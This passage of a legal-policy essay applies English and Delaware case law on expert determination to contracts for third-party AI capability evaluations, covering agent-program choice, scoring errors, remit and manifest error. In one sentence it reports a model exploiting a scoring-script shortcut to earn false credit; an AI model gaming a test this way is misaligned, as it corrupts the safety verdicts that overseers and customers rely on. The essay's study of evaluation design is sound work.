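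He looked at the departure's potential effect on both the process and the result, because the actual effect might not be known until much later. Saidov explains that the parties need to be able to judge materiality as soon as the error is discovered.

This reasoning applies closely to AI evaluation. A developer that has the named agent program can rerun a disputed task to check whether its model completes it. If the evaluator used a private program and won't reveal the settings, the developer can't run that check. The departure could therefore be material even if both programs would have given the same score.

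### Instructions and matters of judgement

If every wrong answer counted as a failure to follow instructions, no determination would be final. English courts avoid this by asking whether the parties left the disputed point to the expert's judgement.

Saidov recounts that in *Macro v Thompson*, the expert had to value a share in a company called Earliba based on that company's assets, but used the assets of another company, Macro. Which company's assets to use was not a matter of opinion about valuation, so the valuation failed.

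The court distinguished *Jones v Sherwood Services plc* (1992), in which a firm of accountants had to determine a company's sales. The two sides disagreed about which transactions counted as sales, and the firm left some out. The Court of Appeal held the parties to the firm's figure because deciding what to count was part of its task. The firm's certificate also gave no reasons, so the losing side had little basis for challenging it.

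In the 50-task test, the model might break into a practice network but fail to copy the target file. If the contract lets the evaluator decide what counts as completing a task, its decision to credit the task is final even if most specialists would disagree. If the contract defines completion as copying the file, an evaluator that knowingly credits the break-in alone has applied its own rule instead of the contract's. If it credits the task because it misread a log and thought the model had copied the file, it has made an ordinary mistake. The score is the same in all three cases, so the parties need to know how the evaluator reached it to tell whether they are bound.

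### Experts who did too little

An evaluator can also depart from its instructions by reading them too narrowly. In *Begum v Hossain*, two women who owned an Indian restaurant in equal shares fell out and agreed that Ms Hossain would buy Ms Begum's half at a price fixed by a valuer. Their settlement gave the valuer access to the company's books and records, expressly including the handwritten takings.

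Ms Begum's solicitors sent the valuer a report in which an accountant concluded that the official accounts greatly understated the takings. The valuer based his figure on the official accounts alone. He wrote that it wasn't a valuer's role to decide whether accounts were truthful, and that he had "no alternative" but to rely on them.

In *Begum v Hossain & Anor*, the Court of Appeal set the valuation aside. Mr Justice Roth (2015) accepted that the valuer could have given the handwritten records of takings as much or as little weight as he liked, but the valuer had to consider what they contained. The settlement let him hire an accountant if he needed help. It also told him not to give reasons, but he gave them in a full report, which the court relied on to find that he had misunderstood his task.

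*Shafi v Rutherford* (2014) concerned the price of a share in a dental practice. *Experts*, a note from the accountancy body ACCA, explains that the practice's early accounts had treated certain leases wrongly. The accountant acting as expert saw the error but used the accounts anyway, because he thought his instructions gave him no power to correct it. The Court of Appeal found that the treatment of the leases was within his task. Clyde & Co's *Setting Aside An Expert Determination* (2014) reports that the court ordered a new determination by a different expert.

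An AI evaluator could easily repeat the accountant's error. It might discover that a scoring script gives the model credit for exploiting a shortcut, as METR's reviewers found with GPT-5.4, but report the raw score because the contract names the script. If the contract requires the number of tasks the model "completed", a court might well say that the evaluator should have excluded the false successes. If it requires the script's output, the evaluator would depart from its instructions by correcting that output. An evaluator that isn't sure which the parties meant should ask them before it reports.

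### A right answer for the wrong reasons

In *GSY Hospitality v Gladstone Court*, a recent dispute over the costs of building a luxury hotel, the expert found that the parties had informally agreed to cap Gladstone's share at £800,000. He relied on witness statements and on GSY's failure to challenge earlier payment documents that mentioned the cap. But a clause in the contract allowed only written amendments, and the Supreme Court had confirmed in 2018 that such clauses are effective. By the time of the hearing, Gladstone had admitted that the expert made an error of law.

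Gladstone argued that the cap might be right anyway, because both sides had acted on the shared assumption that it applied, and the law sometimes holds parties to such an assumption. On 11 December 2025, the judge refused to consider this argument. The clause that decided the case made the expert's decisions final "except in the case of manifest error or in relation to questions of law" (quoted in Glover, *GSY Hospitality Ltd v Gladstone Court Developments Ltd*, 2026). The judge read this as an instruction to reach a decision free of legal error. The expert had therefore departed from his instructions in a material respect, as the winning barristers' chambers, 4 Pump Court, puts it in *Expert Determination Overturned by TCC* (2025). The law firm HFW notes in *Expert determination* (2026) that Gladstone's argument might still lead to the same cap in later proceedings.

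In the Nikko hotel case, the tenant was bound by an accountant's supposed misreading of the lease, but GSY was not bound by its expert's error because its contract did not make the expert's decisions on questions of law final. People drafting AI contracts should be careful with exceptions that sound harmless. If a verdict is final "except on questions of scientific method", almost any complaint about the test could be recast as a claim that the evaluator disobeyed its instructions.

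The court set aside only the part of the determination on the cap, which was all that GSY had challenged. Saidov thinks that under English law, a material departure from instructions probably invalidates the whole decision. An evaluator that tests a model for cyber-attacks and biological weapons should therefore issue a separate verdict on each, so that an error in one test doesn't invalidate the other verdict.

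These are probable outcomes for an AI verdict if an English court followed the cases:

| What the evaluator does | Closest case | Is the verdict binding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests an earlier version of the model than the one due for release | Macro | No |
| Uses a private agent program whose settings nobody else can check | Shell | No |
| Decides that a partial break-in is a success, when the contract leaves this to the evaluator | Jones | Yes |
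| Ignores incident logs that the contract tells it to consider | Begum | No |
| Notices a faulty scoring script but wrongly thinks it can't correct the score | Shafi | No |
| Runs the tasks in a different order, each on a fresh machine | None of the seven | Yes, because the change is trivial |

Budget overruns are harder to classify. Suppose a fault lets one attempt run ten minutes over its limit, and the model fails the task anyway. The overrun doesn't change the count, but the losing side could still attack the verdict by citing *Veba*, which was decided in the buyer's favour even though the oil would have passed the agreed test. The contract can prevent this argument by stating that an overrun matters only if the model completes the task in the extra time.

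### The stronger agent program

Under the majority's rule in *Veba*, the developer whose model scored 13 doesn't have to accept the verdict, because the evaluator used a different agent program from the one named in the contract. If the change nearly doubled the score, it wasn't trivial.

The strict rule is easier to defend here than it was for the gasoil. Both density tests measured the same property of the same oil, and the inspector used the better one. A completion rate, however, depends on both the model and the agent program, and the parties chose the 20% limit with a particular program in mind. A model that completes 15% of such tasks on average with the named program has about a 79% chance of scoring 9 or fewer and passing. If the stronger program raises its rate to 22%, that chance falls to 31%. By changing the program, the evaluator has made the limit much stricter without anyone's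 agreement.

The rule looks worse if the model passes. Suppose it completes only 7 tasks with the stronger program. A customer that wanted to get out of the deal could reject the pass. The developer would argue that the model would have done no better with the weaker program named in the instructions, but the sellers in *Veba* lost with a similar argument, even though an agreed fact supported theirs. The pass might stand under Dyson's test, but the developer would have to rule out the possibility that the named program works better on some of the tasks.

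A void verdict does not count as a pass, but the developer may still be able to release the model, depending on the contract's wording. A contract that forbids release until the evaluator validly passes the model makes the developer wait for a proper test. This is much safer than forbidding release only after a valid fail, which lets the developer release the model as soon as the verdict is voided.

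The retest will usually be quick, but it creates the luck problem again. A developer whose model has failed has a strong incentive to search the evaluator's records for a departure, since finding one gives the model another chance to pass. The contract could discourage this by having both sides inspect and approve the set-up before the first run and waive later objections to anything they could have seen. Without such a clause, a party might be able to watch the whole test in silence and object afterwards, as Veba did.

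The main objection to strict instructions is that they can force an evaluator to use a test it knows is weak. If the evaluator had obeyed, the model would have completed about 7 tasks and passed. It would have had to sign that verdict while believing that anyone with a modern agent program could do far more damage with the model. Unlike the buyer and seller in *Veba*, the victims of a cyber-attack would have had no say in choosing the test.

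That is a good reason to write better instructions, but it doesn't justify letting evaluators ignore them, because an evaluator who can choose a harder test after signing can also choose an easier one.

### Instructions that can change

The simplest way to keep a test current is to make that part of the evaluator's duty. The contract could require the strongest agent program available on the day of the test, so that an evaluator who used a newer one would be following its instructions. But the losing side could then argue that another program was stronger, and that the evaluator had departed from its instructions by not using it. A better clause would require the program that the evaluator honestly considers strongest. The choice would then be a matter of judgement, as in *Jones*. The settlement in *Begum* did the same for one part of the valuation, leaving any discount on the shares to the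 valuer's "absolute discretion".

This flexibility would give the developer less certainty, since it could not know when it signed how hard the test would be. The parties could reduce the problem by running an older model with the same program and raising the limit if that model's score has also risen. This makes sense only if they are confident that the older model is still safe with the stronger program. Otherwise they would be raising the limit just as attacks became easier.

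Alternatively, the contract could name one program and include a procedure for replacing it. The evaluator might propose a new program at least two weeks before the test, and the other parties might have five days to object. If they objected, a specialist they had chosen in advance would decide, and adjust the limit if necessary. The named program would stay in place until the specialist decided. The contract should identify the exact version and list the updates that the evaluator may install without asking, such as security fixes.

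Any change should be in writing and come from someone with authority to agree to it. Engineers often settle technical details in chat messages, and a developer's engineer might tell the evaluator to use the new program that way. If the contract allows only signed amendments, as GSY's did, the evaluator may be unable to rely on that message when the model fails.

The evaluator could also run both programs, which is probably the best solution when the budget allows. It would base the verdict on the named program, so the verdict would remain valid, and disclose the danger by reporting the other score as a comment. The developer in the example would get its pass at 7, and its customers would learn that the model completed 13 tasks with better software. The parties could also attach a consequence to the second score. For example, a score of 10 or more might oblige the developer to wait 14 days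 while the parties decided whether to tighten the limit.

Whichever approach the parties choose, the report should identify the evaluator's methods. Cresswell sets out the accreditation rules that applied to the gasoline inspectors' laboratory in 1996. A certificate had to identify the test method and any deviation from the specification. The laboratory had to issue later corrections in a separate supplement and promptly tell its clients about anything that cast doubt on a result.

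But disclosure only helps if someone reads it. The gasoline certificates showed that the inspectors had used the wrong method, yet the inspection company's own office didn't notice before the ship sailed. An AI evaluator's report could begin with a short table that compares each instruction with what the evaluator did, including the model version, agent program, budget and scoring rule. Someone other than the tester should check the table before the developer releases the model.

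### Who should write them

The more strictly courts hold evaluators to their instructions, the more power they give to whoever writes those instructions. A developer could choose a weak agent program, a small computing budget, or tasks it knows its model can't do. The evaluator would then have to follow those choices to produce a binding verdict. On the earlier figures, choosing the weaker program raises the model's chance of passing from 31% to 79%, which is more than the developer would gain from a second attempt with the stronger one.

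A North Sea case shows how a company under review can try to limit an expert's review. Apache and a partner had bought interests in two oil fields from Esso, Shell and BP, which remained liable for part of the cost of dismantling the fields. Each year, Apache had to submit a plan estimating that cost and the value of the remaining oil. The plan determined how much security Apache and its partner had to provide, and an expert would settle any disagreement about it. In *Apache North Sea Limited v Neo Energy Central North Sea Limited*, Judge Pelling (2023) observed that the sellers wanted enough security to protect them, while Apache wanted to provide as little as possible. He found it unsurprising that Apache wanted to limit what the expert could review.

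The two sides asked the court to settle the meaning of the instructions before the expert began. This was sensible, because the loser could otherwise have attacked the expert's decision, but it was slow. The agreement had 68 pages of clauses and 93 of appendices, and Apache drew up a list of 24 issues that its opponents considered repetitive and too general. The parties selected their expert on 20 January 2023 but agreed not to appoint him until the judgment, which came on 23 June even though the court had expedited the trial. An AI developer could replace its model in that time, so its contract should name someone who can settle the meaning of an instruction within a day or two.

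The developer should see a draft of the instructions for its own test, because it knows which tasks would damage a live system or expose trade secrets, and it may spot a broken scoring script that nobody else would. But it shouldn't have the final say. The evaluator should advise on methods, though it may favour tests it already owns and can run cheaply. A large customer or a regulator is better placed to make the final choice, because it gains little from a test that is too easy. For evaluations under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have much of this power.

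If the developer and the evaluator are the only parties, they could publish the name of the agent program, the budget and the pass mark before testing starts, but keep the tasks secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. If the program was a year out of date, outside researchers could then point this out in time for it to be replaced.

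## When an evaluator decides more than it was asked

An evaluator can follow every instruction in its contract and still decide more than it was asked to. In the 50-task test, it might use the named agent program, keep to the budget and count 9 successes, so the model passes. During the test, however, its staff notice that the developer keeps the model's weights on poorly protected servers, where a thief could copy them and strip out the safeguards. Because of this, the evaluator refuses to approve the release.

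The evaluator may be right about the servers. But it was hired to decide only whether the model completed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so an English court would probably treat the count as binding and let the developer ignore the refusal. The count would have been binding even if the evaluator had overlooked a tenth success. Under the formula that Mr Justice Knox used in the Nikko hotel case, an answer binds the parties even if it is wrong, as long as it answers the question they asked.

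The formula is easy to apply to the servers, since a question about cyber-attack tasks clearly does not cover them. It is much harder to apply when the parties disagree about what they asked.

### Who decides what the question was

In *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (Court of Appeal, 2011), the parties had tried to let an expert decide this. Barclays had put £250 million into two hedge funds set up by a former employee, Alan Burnell, and had become a partner in the firm that managed their investments. After Barclays withdrew its money, Burnell's side argued that the bank's profits on its own investment belonged in the partners' shared pool.

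The partnership agreement let an accountant settle disputes about each partner's share of the profits. It also let the accountant settle disputes about the extent of the accountant's own powers, and made the decision final. Barclays went to court anyway and won, because the accountant could act only once Burnell had allocated the profits and 30 days had passed, and Burnell had never allocated them. The clause about the accountant's own powers made no difference, since it applied only to an accountant whom the parties could validly appoint.

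Lord Justice Thomas held that a court always makes the final decision on what an expert has authority to decide, even if the contract says that the expert does. He also refused to give the clause the broad reading that English judges give arbitration clauses. They read those broadly because they assume that businesses want one tribunal for all their disputes. Parties who send only some disputes to an expert have usually chosen to leave the others to the courts, so a judge has no reason to favour a broad or a narrow reading.

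An AI developer could exploit a precondition like the one in Nylon. If the evaluator's power begins when the developer submits a final version of the model, the developer may escape the verdict by launching a "preview" and never submitting a final version. The evaluator could test the preview on its own initiative, but the result wouldn't bind anyone. It would be safer for the power to begin on a date the developer can't avoid by relabelling its product, such as the day anyone outside the training team first uses the model.

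The Court of Appeal was willing to rule on the accountant's remit before the accountant did any work, because an accountant who decided the whole dispute without the power to do so would have wasted the effort. But its judgment came 16 months after Barclays started the case, and the parties had already settled. An AI contract could let the person who decides what instructions mean also give a provisional ruling on remit within a day or two. A court could overrule that person later, though by then the parties might not care enough to ask it to.

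### Questions of law

Suppose the model completes 12 tasks. The developer accepts that it can't release the model, but starts using it to write the company's own software. The contract doesn't define "release". The evaluator decides that the word includes internal use and tells the developer to stop.

Whether that decision binds the developer depends on who has the power to interpret the contract. The main case is the House of Lords' decision in *Mercury Communications Ltd v Director General of Telecommunications* (1995). Mercury had to pay British Telecommunications (BT) for connecting calls between their networks, but they couldn't agree on the price. Their contract let the telecoms regulator set it using the principles in BT's licence. The licence allowed BT to recover its "fully allocated costs", and the regulator included a share of BT's total costs. Mercury argued that the phrase covered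 only the extra costs of serving Mercury.

The Lords let Mercury put the question to a court. Lord Slynn reasoned that the companies had wanted the regulator to apply the licence's principles "as correctly interpreted", so the regulator had not done what they asked if he misread those principles. If he read them correctly, his application of them to the facts might be beyond challenge unless he had acted fraudulently.

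Lord Justice Hoffmann, dissenting in the court below, had reached the same result, and the Nylon judges adopted his explanation. He defined an expert's authority as "the power to make the wrong decision". An expert often has to work out what a word means to do the job, but the parties haven't necessarily agreed to accept the expert's reading. A court can find the correct meaning of an ambiguous word, whereas a loose standard leaves the expert to judge whether the facts meet it.

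"Release" looks ambiguous. Either it includes internal use or it doesn't, and a court would probably decide that for itself. "Adequate safeguards" is a loose standard, so the evaluator's judgement should stand. Some questions need decisions from both the court and the evaluator. If a contract bars any model that could cause $1 billion of "property damage", a court may have to decide whether the phrase includes a hospital's lost income, but the evaluator would estimate how much damage an attack could do.

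Judges disagree about whether a court can correct the expert's reading. Knox refused to do so in Nikko. Lord Neuberger questioned that result in Nylon, where he doubted that an expert's decision on a point of law should be final. He gave the example of an expert who misreads a company's rules and values its shares as if the owner needed the board's permission to sell them. If the owner could sell them freely, the expert has arguably not valued the shares that the parties meant. Neuberger also doubted that businesses would want an accountant's or surveyor's view of the law to be final, when courts can sometimes review even an arbitrator's legal rulings.

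The Court of Appeal responded to Neuberger's remarks in *Premier Telecom Communications Group Ltd and Another v Darren John Webb* (2014). Accountants had valued Webb's 40% of a company at £4.218 million, which the buyers thought far too high. Lord Justice Moore-Bick pointed out that Neuberger's remarks were not part of the decision in Nylon and that neither of the other judges had agreed with them. Thomas had seen "force" in them but wanted to leave the point for a later case. Moore-Bick accepted that a contract could let any legal error invalidate an expert's decision, but thought this would often defeat the purpose of using an expert. According to CMS Law-Now's *Expert valuations* (2014), the court held that the valuation was binding even if the accountants' mistakes involved questions of law.

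Both judges agreed that the contract decides the matter, but they differed over what to assume when it is unclear. Saidov defends his presumption in favour of finality partly by arguing that someone who loses money through a wrong decision is no better off if the expert's mistake was about facts. The presumption works well for technical words such as "attempt" or "completed", which evaluators use every day. It is less convincing for "release", because its meaning determines what the developer may do with the model, and running cyber-attack tests doesn't give evaluators any special skill in deciding that.

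Courts also consider whether an expert is suited to the question. Saidov describes a dispute over a contract to supply and bottle soft drinks, in which the judge refused to make the parties use their chosen expert. The expert came from the soft drinks business, but the dispute was largely about the meaning of the contract and the amount of compensation.

The parties can avoid most of this by defining "release". There are good reasons to include internal use in the definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to outsiders, and argues that audits should cover internal use as well. But the parties should decide whether to include it before the test, when the developer can still take the decision into account.

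If a disputed word remains, the evaluator can follow Neuberger's suggestion that an expert who has to decide a legal point also state what the result would have been on the other reading. For example, it might report that the model completed 9 tasks if only a copied file counts as success, and 12 if a break-in is enough. A court that disagreed with the evaluator's reading could then use the other figure without ordering a new test.

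### Experts and arbitrators in Delaware

Many US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law may well govern American AI contracts. The state's courts distinguish sharply between an expert, who normally decides a particular factual question, and an arbitrator, who can decide a whole dispute and award a remedy.

The Delaware Court of Chancery gave the fullest explanation in *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC* (2018). Informa had bought a company from Penton, and they disagreed about how to treat $40 million of tax deductions. Informa would owe Penton about $600,000 under its own approach and roughly $16 million under Penton's. Their contract sent such disputes to the accountants Ernst & Young, acting as "an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator".

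Penton wanted to show the accountants some early drafts of the deal and have them decide whether they could consider the drafts. An arbitrator could have made that decision, but Vice Chancellor Laster held that the accountants, as experts, could not, because the parties hadn't given them power to interpret the contract. He interpreted it himself and found that it barred the drafts. The accountants could still consult tax law and accounting standards, which they needed to do their job.

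Laster relied on *Chicago Bridge v Westinghouse*, a 2017 case in which the buyer of a business wanted an independent auditor to decide whether the seller's past accounts had followed accepted accounting standards. Although an auditor is well qualified to answer that question, the Delaware Supreme Court held that this one had no power to do so, because the contract let it decide only a narrow set of disputes about adjusting the price. The auditor had just 30 days and could consider only written submissions, which would have been a strange way to settle a much larger dispute.

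That case is similar to the one about the servers. Even if the evaluator employed the best security specialists in the country, their skill wouldn't give it the authority to decide a question the parties had kept for themselves.

According to Laster, a contract can let an expert decide the limits of its own remit. A dispute between the drug company Kiromic and Jason Terrell, a former director, suggests that courts may still review that decision. Terrell's stock option agreement sent disputes about its meaning to a committee of Kiromic's board. In a 2022 Delaware opinion, the judge compared the problem to a "Mobius strip", because a court could not decide whether the clause covered the dispute without interpreting the agreement, which was the committee's job.

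The judge let the committee decide first. It sided with the company, and the judge then dismissed Terrell's claim, according to Justia's *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc*. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in 2023. It held that judges could review both the committee's view of its own authority and its reading of the options, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc* (2024) recounts. Terrell won a further appeal before the Delaware Supreme Court (2025). Judges might be more willing to defer to an independent evaluator than to a committee of one party's own board, which is easy to distrust. But even if an AI contract lets the evaluator define its own powers, courts in England and Delaware could probably still review how it defined them.

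Calling the evaluator an arbitrator may not widen its powers either. Wachtell Lipton (2026) describes an August 2026 court decision about the sale of a video monitoring business. The seller would receive up to $6 million more if revenue reached a target. The buyer reported revenue just below the target, and the seller accused it of sidelining the founder and breaking other promises. The contract called an accountant's decision an "arbitration award", but the court treated the accountant as an expert who could measure the revenue but not decide whether the buyer had broken its promises.

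In *ArchKey v Mona* (2023), the contract called the accountant an "arbitrator", but the court again found that the parties had agreed to an expert determination (Mondaq's *ArchKey Intermediate Holdings Inc. v. Mona*). The Delaware Supreme Court, however, has treated a clause about a similar later payment as an arbitration clause that also covered claims for breach of contract (Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Breach Claims Covered by ADR Provision*).

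Splitting a dispute this way can be slow. If a customer claims that the developer hid logs from the evaluator, a court may have to decide whether that broke the contract before the evaluator can finish counting the tasks. Parties who want one body to decide everything can choose arbitration and state expressly that the arbitrator may rule on the law.

They also need to choose the governing law carefully. A survey cited in Penton found that 24 American states still distinguished experts from arbitrators, while 22 no longer did. The same evaluation clause could therefore give the evaluator much wider powers in one state than in another.

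### Keeping the valid part of a verdict

When an evaluator decides more than it was asked, the part of its verdict within its remit can still stand, which is unlikely if the evaluator materially departs from its instructions. In *Level Properties v Balls Brothers*, which Saidov cites, an expert setting a new rent misread the lease and failed to value the premises as two separate lettings. Only the part of the decision that depended on the misreading ceased to be binding.

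A court could similarly strike the evaluator's refusal over the servers and leave the count of 9, but only because the evaluator had kept the refusal separate from the count. Suppose the evaluator had counted two partial break-ins as successes because anyone who stole the model would have plenty of time to finish the attacks. Its worry about security would then be part of the score, and the court would have no valid count to keep.

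The same rule applies to praise. If the evaluator reports 9 successes and adds that the model is safe for public use, a customer must accept the count but can still refuse the model for another reason.

Courts can't always tell whether an expert exceeded their remit or departed from the required method. Saidov mentions a Singapore case in which an expert valued an insurance claim at the wrong date, and the court treated the mistake as both. An AI evaluator might similarly test the June version of a model when the contract specified the May version. One lawyer could argue that the evaluator had answered a question about the wrong model, and another that it had done the right task with the wrong material.

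Saidov thinks it is unjustifiable for the legal effect of a mistake to depend on its label. He would define the remit in general terms, such as measuring the model's ability to attack networks, and treat details like dates and software as instructions. This makes the boundary clearer, but it also means that more mistakes invalidate the whole verdict. An AI contract can avoid this by stating that if the answer to one question is invalid, the other answers remain in force, however a court classifies the mistake.

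### Reporting a danger and blocking a release

The evaluator should still be able to tell someone about the servers, even if its power to bind the developer is narrow. The reasons for limiting that power mostly don't apply to reporting.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope of an audit as problems emerge, and to look at information security and internal decision-making as well as the model. This is sensible for an audit that leads to a report, but if the verdict is binding, an evaluator that disliked a passing score could use the same freedom to look for another reason to block the release.

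There is little public evidence of how existing contracts handle an evaluator that decides more than it was asked. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give evaluators access to private information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. They add that developers can strongly influence the scope of these assessments and whether anyone publishes them. An evaluator bound by a strict confidentiality clause might be unable to warn even a customer about to install the model.

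Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk but could not itself stop the model. A private contract could copy this arrangement by exempting serious dangers from the confidentiality clause and naming the people the evaluator may warn. The developer should normally get a day or two to correct factual errors before the evaluator warns anyone, unless the danger is too urgent.

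There are good reasons not to make such a warning binding. The testers only glimpsed the servers and may not know about the developer's other protections. The developer had no chance to present evidence about its security, because it thought the evaluation was about something else. If the evaluator could refuse approval for any danger it came across, it would have a general veto, when the developer had agreed only to a 20% limit.

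But under a narrow remit, the evaluator would have to pass a model even if it believed that thieves could steal the model the next day. The developer could read the evaluator's warning and release the model anyway, and customers might see only that it had passed. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when people examine one part of a system and draw a conclusion about the whole.

This objection is strong enough to justify letting some warnings briefly delay a release. The contract could list a few dangers outside the main test, such as poorly protected model weights or signs that the model can help build biological weapons. If the evaluator had reasonable grounds to report one, the developer would have to wait 14 days while a specialist in that subject decided whether the release could go ahead. The evaluator would stay within its remit because the parties would have agreed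 to the pause in advance.

False alarms would be expensive, though less so than the 45-day hold discussed earlier. On the same assumptions, a 14-day pause could cost the developer about $64 million, so it would have to reduce the chance of the $20 billion incident by about a third of a percentage point to be worthwhile. The list should therefore be short, and the evaluator should be able to trigger only one pause per danger unless it finds new evidence.

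For dangers that aren't on the list, the evaluator can at least keep customers from assuming that a pass rules them out. It could write that the model completed 9 of the 50 tasks and met the contract's limit, but that the evaluation didn't cover the developer's security and the evaluator has separately warned the developer about the servers.

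## Which mistakes should undo a verdict?

In English law, an ordinary mistake doesn't undo an expert's decision, so a count of 9 out of 50 would normally stand even if the true figure was 11.

Many contracts soften the rule by making the expert's decision final "in the absence of manifest error". Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)* explains that parties add such an exception when they don't want to be bound by the expert's mistakes. This exception protects them less than they might expect, because most mistakes aren't manifest.

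### An error that nobody could defend

English judges use two main definitions of manifest error. In *Veba*, the gasoil case, Lord Justice Simon Brown described manifest errors as "oversights and blunders" so obvious, and so obviously capable of affecting the result, that they "admit of no difference of opinion". In *IIG Capital LLC v Van Der Merwe*, Mr Justice Lewison preferred to define them as errors that are "obvious or easily demonstrable without extensive investigation".

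The UK Supreme Court approved both in *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings Ltd v Blacks Outdoor Retail Ltd* (2023). A shop's lease made the landlord's certificate of the service charge conclusive unless it contained a "manifest or mathematical error" or involved fraud. The court stressed that an arguable error is not enough, even if the complaint later proves right.

Lawyers still describe the exception differently. Ashurst's *Manifest Error in Expert Determination* limits it to errors that are plain on the face of the decision. In *Manifesting grounds for challenge*, the barrister Hanke (2026) reads the Supreme Court as saying that errors don't always have to meet that test, and that how easy they must be to demonstrate depends on the context. He also cites a 2018 case that lets courts consider sophisticated argument and outside evidence.

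Hanke's version is much more useful for AI evaluation. A report that a model completed 9 of 50 tasks looks sensible even if the total is wrong, and a reader can discover the error only by opening the logs.

### West Ham and the £18 million option

A dispute involving West Ham United shows how much parties can still argue about under a manifest error clause. E20, a public body, holds the main lease of London's Olympic stadium. In 2013, it gave the football club's owner, WH Holding, a 99-year right to play matches there. If the club's main owners later sold shares at a high enough price, E20 would receive a rising percentage of the value above £125 million.

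*VAR*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes how a Czech investor called 1890 Holdings acquired 27% of WH Holding in November 2021. The investor bought 187 existing shares for over £25.8 million and 688 new ones for £125 million. It also paid £18 million for an option to buy another 1,022 shares for £282 million.

Both sides agreed that the sale of existing shares entitled E20 to more than £2.5 million. E20 wanted another £3.6 million because it counted the £18 million option payment as part of the same transaction. WH Holding replied that the option was a separate transaction, which didn't reach the £125 million threshold on its own.

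They referred the question to an expert, whom Local Government Lawyer names as the senior barrister Terence Mowschenson. He sided with E20. The agreement listed three ways, joined by "or", to calculate what a buyer had paid. Mowschenson used one for the shares and another for the option, and combined the results.

WH Holding sued in December 2023. Thirteen months later, a High Court judge found two manifest errors. He held that "or" allowed only one method for each transaction, and that the shares and the option were separate transactions anyway. According to RPC's *Manifest error in expert determinations*, he called the provisions "admirably clear" and described applying them as "doing the mathematics". Bird & Bird's *Victory for West Ham* reports that E20 had to repay the £3.6 million.

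On 23 February 2026, the Court of Appeal unanimously restored the expert's decision. Lord Justice Phillips accepted that WH Holding's interpretation had force, and that a court deciding the question itself might prefer it. But the definition of a transaction was wide enough to cover the whole deal, and "or" could mean that each part of the deal had its own method. The expert could also consider the clause's purpose of giving E20 a share of the owners' gains. The expert had chosen "a different starting point" from the judge's, and it was at least arguable.

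The judgment also settled some points about method:

- WH Holding argued that a contractual formula has one correct answer, so an expert who misreads it makes a manifest error. Phillips saw no reason to treat formulas differently from other terms. A challenger must show that the expert's reading was "so obviously wrong that it will admit of no difference of opinion".
- E20 argued that a "limited" investigation meant one without argument from opposing lawyers. The court disagreed, and Hanke concludes that even an ordinary trial is compatible with a finding of manifest error.
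- A judge doesn't have to decide whether an alleged error is obvious before deciding whether it is an error at all. In Hanke's reading, the judge should first find out whether the expert was wrong and then ask whether the error was manifest.

RPC reads that last point as permission to take the two steps in that order. The Court of Appeal didn't say which interpretation was correct, because it was satisfied that the expert's wasn't obviously wrong.

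A judge who takes the steps in Hanke's order may have to hear much of the argument the parties appointed an expert to avoid, in order to find out whether the expert was wrong. The manifest error exception then makes a challenger less likely to win without making the lawsuit much cheaper. This case took 26 months, with an extra £3.6 million at stake in a deal worth far more. The outcome was also hard to predict, since the High Court judge thought the errors were beyond argument and three appeal judges did not.

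### Paying for debts as if they were assets

Misreading a contract can still be a manifest error. Adams's *You wait ages for a decision on manifest error* describes how the High Court overturned a determination in *Nawaz-Khan v UAP Ltd* soon after the West Ham decision. The dispute was over the sale of the Alltrust Group, a pensions administration business, at a price that depended on its accounts. According to Mondaq's *Paying for fresh air*, the sellers' interpretation would have made the buyer pay extra for the group's liabilities, as if they were assets.

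In a simplified version, a company that owns £5 million of property and owes £1 million is worth £4 million. Adding the debt instead of subtracting it gives £6 million, so the price rises with the company's debt. Nobody would knowingly agree to that. Hanke quotes the judge as finding that the expert had ignored the clause's "obvious" meaning and followed an "irrational" and "arithmetically incorrect" calculation.

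West Ham's expert reached a result that a sensible business might have wanted, while the expert in *Nawaz-Khan* did not. That is probably the best practical way to tell the cases apart, and it works for AI contracts too. An evaluator that read the 20% limit backwards, and passed only models that completed more than 20% of the attacks, would make the same kind of mistake as the *Nawaz-Khan* expert.

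### Two ways to get from 9 to 11

The evaluator reports a score of 9 out of 50, and the model passes. A customer opens the log and finds that the evaluator itself marked 11 tasks as completed, so somebody added them up wrongly. The correct rate is 22%, and the model should have failed. This is a manifest error because no honest person could dispute it after five minutes with the log.

The customer might instead find nine clear successes and two transcripts (records of what the model did) that are hard to score, because the model copied only part of the target file before its budget ran out. The evaluator scored both as failures because the file was incomplete. The customer's specialist would score them as successes because the stolen part contained the passwords, which also brings the total to 11 completed tasks. But if the contract doesn't cover partial copies, the pass stands, even though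 the customer may well have the better argument, as WH Holding perhaps did.

| What the reviewer finds | Correct rate | Manifest error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The log marks 11 tasks as completed, but the report gives 9 | 22%, a fail | Yes |
| The log marks 8 tasks as completed, but the report gives 9 | 16%, still a pass | No, because correcting it can't change the verdict |
| Two of the evaluator's failures could reasonably be successes | 18% or 22% | No |
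| Five tasks crashed before the model could start, and the evaluator counted them as failures | 18% of 50 tasks, or 20% of the 45 that ran | Probably not, if the contract doesn't mention crashes |
| The evaluator read the limit backwards and passed a model that completed 30 tasks | 60%, a fail | Yes |

The crashes are the closest parallel to West Ham. The contract refers to 50 listed tasks, which supports dividing by 50. But a model can't fail an attack it never attempted, and its customers would have good reason to want the five crashed tasks excluded. Excluding them would raise the rate to exactly 20%, so the model would no longer be under the limit. A reviewer looking for manifest error would have to accept either calculation.

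Better drafting can close some of these gaps. The contract could require two people to score each transcript without seeing each other's marks, and count any disagreement as a successful attack by the model, which errs on the side of caution. The two partial copies would then bring the total to 11, and the model would fail with no need for a review.

The parties can also copy the words "or mathematical error" from the lease in *Sara & Hossein*. A fault in the evaluator's scoring software might take a programmer a week to find, so it is hard to call obvious, but once found it may be as certain as a mistake in addition. Hanke suggests wording like this for parties who want wider review of arithmetic, and notes that they can also exclude disputes about the contract's meaning from the manifest error clause. Parties who want to be able to challenge every mistake should leave out "manifest".

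### A router that let the models skip a stage

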